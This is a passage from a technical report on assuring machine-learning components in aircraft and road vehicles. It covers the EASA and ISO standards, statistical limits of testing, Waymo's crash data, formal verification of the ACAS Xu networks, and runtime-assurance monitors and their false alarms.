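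The study covers seven EASA objectives and states that these are not enough for a complete assurance case. It reports that its ODD is more detailed than others for the same task. The detail is useful to a developer, but a detailed list can still omit an important condition. Collision avoidance is also an easier case than runway detection, which has no table of correct answers to check against. For collision avoidance, the original tables supply a correct answer for every entry, so a developer can find where the network is wrong and store the right advice in a small extra table.

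The FAA has gone further with a simpler function. Collins Aerospace developed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It is classified as Level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the recommendation. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, report that the company described the network and its ODD, the training data and process, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance in an approved issue paper. This is a rare public example of an authority accepting a set of evidence for a named network, although agreeing on a method does not certify the product.

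### What the road-vehicle standards add

Carmakers combine three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), each covering a different source of danger. They have no single counterpart to EASA's process.

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electrical or electronic equipment malfunctions, such as when a memory fault corrupts the weights of a pedestrian detector. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well people could control the outcome. They then assign an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the most demanding. The standard's software methods rely on written requirements and code coverage, so they have the same weakness as DO-178C when behaviour is learned from data.

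A detector can also miss a pedestrian when nothing has malfunctioned. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards caused by gaps in the specification, limits in performance and foreseeable misuse. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as a low sun behind a person with an umbrella, and then improve the system or restrict where it operates. They also have to argue that the dangerous situations they have not yet discovered pose an acceptably small risk. The standard addresses the kind of error that matters most for machine learning, but it applies to any technology and gives less detail on how to build a data set or train a model.

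ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplies much of that detail and comes closest to EASA's learning assurance. It covers safety requirements for the AI component, the life cycle of data sets, design and testing, the assurance argument, and monitoring after release. For the pedestrian detector, the developer would write a data requirement that addresses the umbrella problem, collect and label suitable images, and show that the retrained model meets its target. ISO issued the document as a publicly available specification, which needs less consensus than a full international standard. The document leaves the developer to justify the target, so two manufacturers could follow it and accept different miss rates.

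### When one network drives the car

All these methods work best when the ML component has a limited task. In a conventional automated car, one component finds pedestrians, another predicts where they will walk, and a third plans the car's path. Engineers can write a requirement for each component and compare its output with a correct answer. An end-to-end network converts images directly into driving commands, so it has no separate pedestrian detector to specify.

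Engineers then cannot write requirements at any level below the behaviour of the whole car. The ODD has to include everything that could affect driving, from road markings to a police officer's hand signals. Under ISO 26262, engineers can give different parts of a system different integrity levels if they can show that a fault in one part won't disturb another. A single network has no such separation, so all of it must meet the integrity level of its most dangerous task.

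A box labelling a pedestrian is either right or wrong, but a recording of human driving used as a label shows only one acceptable choice, and there may be others. If the human passed a parked van slowly and the network waits behind it, the difference is not necessarily an error. Recordings of careful drivers also contain few near-accidents, the situations where the network's response matters most.

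A fixed test set is less informative for the same car, because the car's actions determine which images it receives next. A network that steers slightly too far to the right will receive images from a position the human driver never occupied. Small errors can build up this way even when each command is almost correct compared with the recording. Developers therefore have to test the network in simulation or on the road, where its commands control the car.

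Japan's concern about finding root causes applies to these tests as well as to accidents, because a car may brake late either because the network missed the pedestrian or because it misjudged the distance. Some developers add outputs that show, for example, where the network has detected people. These can help an investigator, but a network could mark a pedestrian correctly and still fail to brake, so the outputs are evidence about the driving only if the developer shows that the driving commands depend on them.

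## What testing and mathematical proof can show

A developer who has trained and documented a network still has to show that it fails rarely enough. Tests can estimate how often it fails, but confirming a lower failure rate takes more testing. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a set, provided that someone can define the set and state the right output for it.

### What a clean test record proves

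Suppose a component fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can reject any value of p that would have made such a clean record unlikely, and by convention "unlikely" means a chance below 5 per cent. The limit is therefore the value of p for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

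Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 3,000 landings without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that a runway detector fails on no more than one landing in 1,000. If the detector fails once in those 3,000 landings, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or one landing in 630.

The rule also applies to flight hours. The FAA allows a minor failure about once in 1,000 flight hours, and showing this takes 3,000 hours without a failure, or about four months of continuous operation by one aircraft. The limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion hours. Showing that takes three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night about 342 years. An independent monitor can lower the reliability required of the network itself, but no test programme can confirm the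 one-in-a-billion figure directly.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the more recent rate of about one death per 80 million miles, the fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles.

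A fleet that is only as safe as human drivers would probably have at least one death over that distance, so it would rarely pass. Kalra and Paddock calculate that measuring such a fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the equivalent test for injuries would require only about four million miles without a reported injury.

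All these figures assume that the trials resemble real use. If a detector fails only in fog and the testers never flew in fog, a million landings without a failure give no information about that problem. The trials also have to be independent, so 10,000 images from 50 approaches count for much less than images from 10,000 separate approaches. And someone has to notice every failure, including those that cause no harm.

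The software must also stay the same. A clean record applies only to the version that produced it, so strictly the count starts again after every update. For conventional code, a developer can sometimes show that a change could not have affected a particular function. This is much harder to show for a retrained network, because training can alter any of the weights.

### Why generalisation bounds are too loose

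EASA asks for a limit on how much worse a model performs on new data than in training, called a generalisation bound. The bound has to allow for luck, because training chooses the weights to suit the training data, so a low training error may partly be due to chance. The more networks the training could have produced, the more likely it is that one of them has a low training error by chance.

A simple bound counts those possible networks. If there are H of them and n independent training images, then with 95 per cent confidence

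true error ≤ training error + √((ln H + 3) / 2n)

For a tiny network with 10,000 weights, each stored as one of 256 values, the number of possible networks, H, is 256 to the power of 10,000, so ln H is about 55,450. With a million training images, the margin is √(55,453 / 2,000,000), or about 0.17. A network that gets 1 per cent of its training images wrong could therefore get up to 18 per cent of new images wrong. Reducing the margin to one error in 100,000 images would take about 280 trillion training images.

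For a network with ten million weights, the same formula gives a margin of more than 500 per cent. Since no error rate can exceed 100 per cent, this bound is useless.

Testing the finished network on fresh images gives a much tighter bound on its error rate, because the developer has already chosen the network and the bound need not allow for a lucky choice among many candidates. If the network makes no errors on a million independent test images, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about three in a million. Researchers have derived tighter generalisation bounds than the simple one, but no method that relies only on n samples can do better than about 3/n. A component with a failure rate just below 3/n has more than a 5 per cent chance of passing all n trials, so the tester cannot rule it out at that confidence level. These bounds also assume that new images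 come from the same source as the old ones, which is often their most doubtful assumption.

### Simulation and the search for rare failures

Most miles on the road are uneventful and provide little evidence of how a car handles an emergency. A simulator can skip them. As an invented example, suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in every 100,000 miles. A developer simulates this 30,000 times, with different speeds, distances and lighting, and the car never hits anyone. By the zero-failure rule, the car hits the pedestrian in at most one in 10,000 such encounters, or once in a billion miles. Showing the same limit on the road would take three billion miles of driving.

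Developers can also use a program to search for failures. For example, the program can vary a pedestrian's speed, the gap between parked cars and the height of the sun, keeping the changes that bring the car closer to a collision. This often finds failures faster than random sampling, and developers can then correct them. Because the search favors cases close to a collision, the share that end in a crash is not a crash rate. To calculate a rate, developers have to weight each case by how often it occurs in real traffic.

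Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tried out a scheme for independent testing on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown dangerous situations. Moderate errors in the simulator would not change the verdict when the gap is this large, but they could for a system that drives about as well as a person.

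The developer therefore has to show that the simulator is accurate enough for the claim it supports. The runway detector that learned from X-Plane pictures did poorly on pictures from other sources, so checking that simulated camera images look realistic to a person is not enough. A better check is to recreate real recordings in the simulator and compare the network's outputs on the real and simulated versions.

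A simulator's physics needs a stated margin of error. If a simulated car stops 30 centimetres short of a pedestrian but the simulator can misjudge stopping distance by 50 centimetres, the car has not passed. The simulated people must also behave plausibly, because a car looks safer than it is if other drivers always brake for it. The assumed frequency of hazards matters just as much. If pedestrians actually step out once in 10,000 miles, ten times as often as the developer assumed, the developer's limit of one collision in a billion miles becomes one in 100 million.

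Track tests can check some of this, and are most useful when they repeat the simulated near misses and crashes, because a simulator that matches reality on easy manoeuvres may still be wrong about hard ones. Even an accurate simulator contains only the hazards that somebody thought to model, so 30,000 simulated encounters with pedestrians without incident are no evidence of how the vehicle would respond to a fallen power line.

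### How driverless fleets compare with human drivers

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has driven enough miles for a direct comparison with human drivers. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared the two groups' rates for eleven types of crash in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. They calculated the human rates from police-reported crashes and state mileage figures. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* gives the main percentages.

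Waymo also worked with the reinsurer Swiss Re on a study of insurance claims, which do not depend on whether anyone called the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises that study and an earlier crash comparison. The last row of the table is Waymo's own running total, which has not been peer-reviewed.

| Comparison | Miles without a driver | Human benchmark | Result for Waymo |
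|---|---|---|---|
| Crash study, 2024 | 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes, adjusted for road type, vehicle type and underreporting | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer with any injury |
| Crash study, 2025 | 56.7 million | Police-reported crashes and state mileage | 85% fewer with suspected serious injury, 96% fewer at intersections, 92% fewer with pedestrians |
| Insurance study | 25.3 million | Liability claims | 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims; 86% and 90% against newer cars |
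| Waymo's total to June 2026 | Over 270 million | Human crash rates in the same cities | 82% fewer with injury, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

The last result is unlikely to be luck. Waymo gives the human rate for serious crashes as 0.21 per million miles, so human drivers would have had about 57 over that distance. A 95 per cent reduction means Waymo had about three. If the human rate is treated as exact, these rounded figures give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction of about 85 to 99 per cent, and even the lower end is a large improvement.

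Results for single cities are weaker. Waymo had driven about 5.4 million miles in Atlanta (Waymo, 2026), a distance over which human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have a 30 per cent chance of having none over that distance. Minor crashes give clear results much sooner because they are more frequent, as *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explained when the company had driven 6.1 million test miles with trained operators.

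Waymo's involvement in these studies is a fair reason for caution. The company reports its crashes to the federal government, so outsiders can check the crash counts, but the mileage figures come from Waymo itself. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does not need mileage because it compares the share of crashes of each type, for every driverless operator that reports them. This method cannot measure crash rates, but the paper describes its results as consistent with the reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes that Kusano and colleagues found.

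The choice of human benchmark can also change the result. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix, so using the wrong city could distort the comparison fourfold. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60 per cent of crashes and 25 per cent of injuries go unreported. Ignoring unreported crashes makes human drivers look too safe, and overestimating them has the opposite effect.

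Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The results are therefore weak evidence about country roads or other companies' cars. Chen and Shladover, in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), found a higher crash rate for Cruise's driverless cars than for Waymo's in the same city. Waymo's totals also combine several years of driving. If the company updated its software during that time, the totals cover more than one version and may not represent the current one.

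The evidence on deaths is much thinner. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, there would be about three deaths in 270 million miles. A fleet with no deaths in that distance would only just have driven far enough to show that it is no worse than human drivers. With one death, it would need about 435 million miles. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis because it includes motorways, rural roads and motorcycles.

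The large reduction in serious crashes probably means fewer deaths too, since many of the same mistakes cause both. But a rare fault that is usually fatal, such as failing to detect a lorry across a fast road, could add several deaths per billion miles without showing up in the record so far.

### What a solver can prove about ACAS Xu

Testing checks one input at a time, while formal verification uses mathematics to check every input in a defined set, even an infinite one. The best-known use of formal verification in transport is on ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) explains that engineers trained 45 small neural networks to replace the system's table of advice, cutting the memory needed from more than 2 gigabytes to less than 3 megabytes.

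Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its relative heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. It then scores five possible instructions, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system gives the instruction with the lowest score.

Developers had earlier tested the collision avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if it had passed them all, by the zero-failure rule it could still fail in up to two encounters per million. A proof can cover every input within stated ranges. One property Katz and colleagues checked is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead, within stated ranges of distance, angle and speed. A program called a solver looks for a counterexample, meaning an input within those ranges that produces the forbidden advice. If the solver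 shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

The difficulty comes from the network's neurons. Each one adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the result if it is positive (the neuron is "on") or zero if it is negative (the neuron is "off"). Once a neuron is known to be on or off, its arithmetic is linear. Solvers handle linear problems well, so the solver can split the problem into cases according to which neurons are on.

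Take a toy network with one input, d, between 0 and 1. Neuron A outputs d − 0.4 and neuron B outputs 0.6 − d, each replaced by zero if negative, and the network adds the two. To prove that the output never exceeds 0.7, the solver considers four cases:

- With A on and B off, d is at least 0.6 and the output is d − 0.4, which is at most 0.6.
- With both on, d is between 0.4 and 0.6 and the output is always 0.2.
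- With A off and B on, d is at most 0.4 and the output is 0.6 − d, which is at most 0.6.
- Both cannot be off, because d would have to be below 0.4 and above 0.6.

The proof covers every value of d, including those nobody would have thought to test. But an ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, which gives up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Reluplex, Katz and colleagues' solver, avoids checking most of them. It starts with a trial solution in which some neurons may have impossible values, repairs these one by one, and splits a neuron into cases only if repeated repairs fail. After splitting about a tenth of the neurons, it could often determine the state of all the others.

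Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties. They proved the one about an aircraft directly ahead, and a similar one, on all 42 networks they tested for each. Another property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it on 41 networks after about 110 hours of computing and ran out of time on four.

Two of the properties were false. For one, a counterexample showed that a network disagreed with the original table, and the developers planned to correct this by retraining. The other property failed on 35 networks, but the engineers decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, so the requirement was at fault. Because Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, its results were also not strictly guaranteed.

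### How far the tools have come

Researchers now compare verification tools in an annual competition, which eight teams entered in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the next year's results. Three tools settled all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, proving 139 properties and refuting 47, each within a 116-second limit. The set includes the property on which Reluplex ran out of time in 2017. The best tools calculate bounds on what each layer of the network can output, then split the problem only where those bounds are too loose.

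The tools also work on some other aviation networks. Collins Aerospace supplied networks that predict how long a mechanical part will last, along with properties to check, such as how the prediction should change as the input readings rise or fall. Seven tools settled all 62 questions about whether the networks had these properties.

Image networks remain harder to verify. The best tool settled 80 per cent of 200 questions about 32-by-32-pixel pictures, a set chosen to leave out the easiest. For networks that recognise traffic signs, the tools had to prove that slight changes to the pixels would not change the network's answer. No tool proved this for any of the 45 questions, but the best one found counterexamples for 36. Counterexamples are still useful because they show the developer definite weaknesses.

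Verification tools can contain bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. An early prototype gave 955 such answers, and the overall winner gave one. A false proof is worse than no proof if an authority relies on it, so Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

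The proof may also not match the aircraft. Most solvers use exact arithmetic, while a flight computer rounds numbers, so an input very close to the limit may give a different result in operation. A proof about the advice also does not show that following it will avoid a collision, because that depends on the sensors and on how both aircraft move as well.

### Why "detects every runway" is not such a property

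An engineer can define "directly ahead" for ACAS Xu as a range of angles. For a network that detects runways in camera images, the solver would need a mathematical description of every image that contains a runway, which nobody has. A program that could decide exactly which images contain a runway would already be a perfect runway detector, so the developer would not need the network.

Giving each pixel a range does not help, because ranges wide enough to include every possible runway image would also include car parks, open sea and random noise. The solver would immediately find one of these as a counterexample, even though the network would be right to report no runway.

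Developers can instead start from one real image. The competition includes a simplified object detector that works on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The tool has to prove that the detector still finds the same object in a given image after any small change to the pixels. This property is precise but covers only images that are almost identical to the original. If the camera moves enough to shift the image by one pixel, a point on the edge of the runway marking can change from dark asphalt to white paint, far more than the proof allows. A thousand such proofs would cover only small changes to a thousand photographs, not the images from the next landing approach.

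Another method describes the images indirectly. In one of the competition's tests, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images, and a second network generates those images from four numbers. Two of the numbers are the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading, and the other two represent changes in the surroundings. A solver can treat both networks as one and check ranges of the four numbers, as it does for ACAS Xu. Nine tools settled all 60 questions in this test.

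The proof covers every image the generator can produce within those ranges. If the generator never produces images of standing water or worn paint, the proof does not cover them, so the developer still needs evidence that the generated images include what a real camera will see.

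## Detecting failures while the system is running

Tests and proofs before approval miss some errors, so engineers also try to limit the harm these can do in service. In runtime assurance, an ML component proposes an action, a simpler program checks whether the aircraft or vehicle is staying within a safe limit, and a switch hands control to a fallback when it isn't. Existing approval methods suit the simpler program, as they suit CLEARSY's safety controller for trains.

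### A simple guard for a complex component

Control engineers proposed this arrangement in 1998 under the name "simplex architecture". ASTM International published an aviation standard based on it, F3269, for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and revised the standard in 2021. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls runtime assurance the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove properties of the neural networks themselves.

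Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain the second edition, which they helped to draft. It divides the system into five parts:

- the complex function, which nobody can fully verify, such as a neural network
- an input manager, which checks sensor data for consistency
- a safety monitor, which looks for misbehaviour and selects a fallback
- a switch
- one or more recovery functions, the standard's name for fallbacks

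Every part except the complex function needs the assurance level required for the hazard. If a failure would be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and fallback must reach Level A, but the network need not. The draft standard ED-324/ARP6983 has no method for assurance above Level C, so runtime assurance could allow a network to be used in a more hazardous function, if the authority accepts the argument.

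The standard also aims to let developers upgrade the complex function after approval with little recertification. But a retrained network that makes more errors will give the monitor more chances to miss one, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

The developer must show that, in every condition in which the network operates, some monitor can detect misbehaviour and some fallback can then keep the aircraft safe. If a monitor relies on GPS and tall buildings block the signal at one end of an airport, the developer must add another monitor or forbid operation there.

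### When the fallback has to take over

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late for the fallback to work. Auto GCAS, an automatic system on the F-16 fighter that contains no machine learning, predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Its designers made it act only after a human pilot would have reacted, so that it rarely disrupts a mission, but it must still leave enough height to pull up.

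Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, express this condition mathematically. Their monitor repeatedly predicts the aircraft's path over the next T seconds, assuming that the fallback takes over now. The current state is safe if

min { smallest value of h along the path, value of h_b after T seconds } ≥ 0

Here h is the margin to the limit, such as the height above a minimum altitude. h_b is zero or more if the aircraft has reached a condition, such as level flight, that the fallback can safely maintain for as long as necessary. The aircraft must therefore stay within the limit throughout the manoeuvre and end it in such a condition.

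In a taxiing example with invented numbers, an aircraft rolls at 10 metres per second with its nose 5 degrees off the centreline, and it must stay within 6 metres of that line. Braking at 2 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop and drifts 2.2 metres sideways in that distance. If the monitor and brakes take a second to respond, it drifts another 0.9 metres. The switch therefore has to act before the aircraft is 2.9 metres from the line, or 1.9 metres if the monitor's position estimate could be off by a metre. At half the speed, the total drift is about 1 metre, so the switch can act much later.

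If the monitor switches too readily, control may flip back and forth between the network and the fallback. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, describes a simulated taxiing system with two networks that perform well in different conditions. In their example, the monitor selects the second network only if the camera image has been blurred for at least 10 seconds and that network has not been active in the past 20 seconds. Such a delay suits conditions that change slowly, like fog. The aircraft in the taxiing example would drift 8.7 metres in 10 seconds, so a monitor for steering errors cannot wait that long.

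Singletary and colleagues avoid abrupt switching by blending the pilot's or network's command with the fallback's. Far from the limit, the aircraft follows the pilot or the network completely. As the margin shrinks, the fallback's share of control grows until it has full control. They found that in 14 scenarios flown on a modified F-16, the system kept the aircraft within every limit on altitude, g-force and area, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

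A human pilot gave the commands, but the method works the same way whatever their source. Fourteen successes do not rule out a failure rate of almost one in five. The tests also concerned limits that an aircraft's ordinary instruments can measure, and checking those is easier than deciding whether a camera has missed an obstacle.

### The taxiing demonstration

Collins Aerospace, Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota applied runtime assurance to a neural network on Boeing's experimental taxiing platform, with funding from the US defence research agency DARPA. The network estimates the position of the runway or taxiway centreline from camera images, and the aircraft steers by that estimate. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes four monitors.

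| Monitor | What it does | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Estimates the distance from the centreline by adding up velocity over time | By preference |
| Conventional computer vision | Finds the painted line by detecting edges and patterns | When GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Estimates the distance by adding up acceleration over time | When neither of the others is available |
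| Confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | To resume after a temporary slowdown or stop |

A selector chooses the position estimate with the smallest expected error. A second program predicts how far the aircraft will be from the centreline when it stops, and commands it to continue, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids some unnecessary stops on the runway. The team generated both programs from formal specifications, with a proof that they are correct.

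To create a fault, the team trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. It trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe in both cases. The demonstration shows that the parts work together when a network is obviously bad. It gives no rate of missed or unnecessary interventions, and a well-trained network would probably fail in less obvious ways.

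The monitor's accuracy matters as much as the network's. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement for TaxiNet, its network for this task, was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. If the monitor in the earlier example could be wrong by 2 metres, it would have to stop the aircraft at 0.9 metres, even though the network was still meeting its requirement.

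Taxiing suits runtime assurance because other instruments can measure the aircraft's position and stopping is usually safe. Cofer asks whether engineers can always find a monitor and a fallback that are simpler to verify than the network. They may not be able to for a pedestrian detector, because noticing every missed pedestrian is as hard as detecting pedestrians.

Boeing has since worked with EASA on a larger experimental taxiing system, which also interprets radio clearances and plans the route. Warwick, in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety*, reports a demonstration on a Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center. According to EASA, the flight crew monitors the system and can override it, so the crew is the fallback.

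### Checking the output or the input

An output monitor checks the network's answer. It might reject a bounding box around the runway that jumps across the image from one frame to the next, or a position that disagrees with GPS. Developers can sometimes calculate the monitor's limits instead of choosing them by hand. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* uses a model of the rest of the system to derive the conditions that the network's outputs must meet for the system to be safe, and a monitor can check these conditions.

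Output monitors have trouble recognizing when a detector has missed an object. *TRIM* (2026), a paper on object detectors for laser scanners, points out that a miss may leave no detection to check, and that networks are often confident when they are wrong.

An input monitor instead checks whether the image is unlike the training data, on the assumption that the network is less reliable there. It can raise an alarm even when the network outputs nothing. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tests a simple one on the runway detector, which works as follows:

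1. Calculate four properties of each of the 6,410 training images: brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, a measure of how varied the pixels are.
2. For each property, fit a curve that describes how often each value occurs.
3. Set cut-offs that exclude the most extreme values, for example the rarest 1 per cent.
4. In operation, calculate the same four properties for each new image.
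5. Reject the image if any property falls outside its range.

The experiment compared this monitor with two others. One checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach cone in the ODD. The other compares numbers from the network's last layer with those the layer produced for correct detections in training. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 new runways, and the detector was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the images by a strict standard.

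| Monitor | Images with an error, correctly rejected | Images without an error, wrongly rejected | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 4.1% | 15.0% | 80% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.9% | 77% |
| Model behaviour | 4.0% | 6.6% | 80% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 52% |

On these images the input monitor was hardly better than chance. It rejected 19.1 per cent of them. The detector was wrong on 21 per cent of the rejected images and 20 per cent of the accepted ones. An unusually bright image is not necessarily difficult, and the detector often failed on images with ordinary values for all four properties.

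The monitor did better when the researchers damaged the images artificially, but mostly by rejecting nearly everything. With moderate out-of-focus blur, it caught every error but also rejected every correct answer. With a moderate frosted-glass effect, the detector was wrong on 38.6 per cent of images and the monitor missed 85 per cent of the errors, probably because the effect changed the four properties very little. The method was deliberately simple, and a more elaborate one could do better, but the paper concludes that monitors of all three kinds still reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems.

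*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports a much better result for a monitor that checks a driving network's outputs for confidence and consistency over time. The monitor caught 29 of 31 failures that occurred without any warning from the network, and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. With so few failures, the true detection rate could be from about 79 to 99 per cent. False alarms could still occur in up to about 3 per cent of normal scenarios, which would be too many for a system in constant use.

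### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent monitor produces mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose 1 output in 10,000 is wrong, and a monitor catches 99 per cent of errors but also rejects 1 per cent of correct outputs. In a million outputs, it catches 99 of the 100 errors and rejects 9,999 of the 999,900 correct outputs. Only 99 of its 10,098 alarms, or about 1 in 100, are real.

A camera that takes 10 images a second produces 1,200 during a two-minute approach, so this monitor would raise about 12 false alarms on every landing. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000. Improving the network does not increase the share of alarms that are real. If only 1 output in a million were wrong and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, about 1 alarm in 10,000 would be real.

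To avoid reacting to false alarms, developers can require several alarms in a row before the switch acts. However, neighbouring video frames are almost identical, so a patch of glare that triggers one false alarm is likely to trigger the next four. Five false alarms in a row are therefore much more likely than the one-in-10-billion chance they would have if they were independent. Waiting for five images also takes half a second, and the fallback may need that time.

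The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the consequences of switching to the fallback. In a landing-guidance example that EASA worked through with the Swiss company Daedalean, the system disables its output when it receives an unfamiliar image or its uncertainty is high, so a false alarm temporarily deprives the pilot of an aid. If the aircraft were landing itself, the same false alarm might force it to abandon the approach. An aircraft that stops on a runway unnecessarily is also a hazard to others.

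### When the model and the monitor fail together

The rate of undetected errors is

P(model wrong and monitor misses) = P(model wrong) × P(monitor misses, given that the model is wrong)

The monitor's overall failure rate can replace the last term only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the model is wrong than at other times. With that substitution, a model that is wrong once in 10,000 outputs and a monitor that fails once in 100 give one undetected error in a million outputs.

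Fog can easily break that assumption. If 1 per cent of images are foggy, and the monitor fails on all of those but works perfectly otherwise, it fails on 1 per cent of images overall. But if half of the model's errors occur in fog, the monitor misses half of all errors. The true rate is then one undetected error in 20,000 outputs, 50 times the rate given by multiplying the two failure rates.

The runway experiment showed this kind of dependence. The model-behaviour monitor missed 80 per cent of the detector's errors on the ordinary test images. With light noise added, the detector was wrong on 32 per cent of images and the monitor missed 88 per cent of those errors. The figures were 60 and 94 per cent with medium noise, and 82 and 94 per cent with heavy noise. The monitor relies on numbers the network calculates, so whatever disturbs the network can disturb the monitor too.

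One remedy is to give the monitor information from outside the detector. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) uses a separate general-purpose vision model to find missed people when the detector's internal signals look normal. This removes one shared cause of failure, but a second model given the same dark image may miss the same person.

Different sensors are better, but they are not automatically independent. In the taxiing demonstration, the conventional vision monitor and the network rely on the same painted line, so worn paint could cause both to fail. The vision estimate also corrects the GPS estimate, and the inertial monitor starts from whichever of the two is better, so an error in one can spread to the others.

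A developer can avoid the multiplication by measuring how many of the model's errors the monitor misses. That measurement includes any dependence between the model's errors and the monitor's misses, provided the errors in the test are like those in service. A miss rate measured on artificially damaged images may not apply to errors on ordinary ones.

### Slow degradation across a fleet

A frozen model stays the same while the world changes. Camera lenses get scratched, runway paint wears away and airports install new lights. Engineers call the resulting change in inputs or performance "drift". Drift may never trigger an alarm on any single flight, because one crew can't notice errors rising from two in 1,000 landings to three.

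Measuring the error rate directly would require someone to label many images with the correct answer. Operators can instead track the share of images that the input monitor rejects, but the runway experiment showed that unfamiliar images and errors are only loosely related. Another approach predicts a detector's overall score from its internal signals, but the predictor learned that relationship from old data, and drift may change it.

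Comparison with another sensor gives firmer evidence. In EASA's landing example, the system records its outputs alongside those of sensors that work differently. If storage is short, it can keep only the cases in which they disagree or the uncertainty is high. When two position estimates differ by more than 4 metres, at least one of them is more than 2 metres out. It follows that

model's error rate ≥ disagreement rate − other sensor's error rate

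If the model and the other sensor disagree by that much on 3 landings in 1,000, and the other sensor is more than 2 metres out on at most 1 in 1,000, then the model is more than 2 metres out on at least 2 in 1,000. The method gives no upper limit on how often the model is that far out, because it misses landings where both make the same error.

Pooling data from many aircraft makes small changes detectable. At a rate of 2 disagreements per 1,000 landings, a fleet that makes 30,000 landings a month would normally have 60, give or take about 15 by chance. If the rate rises to 3 per 1,000, the expected total is 90, which is very unlikely to be chance. A single aircraft with 150 landings a month would average fewer than one disagreement at either rate.

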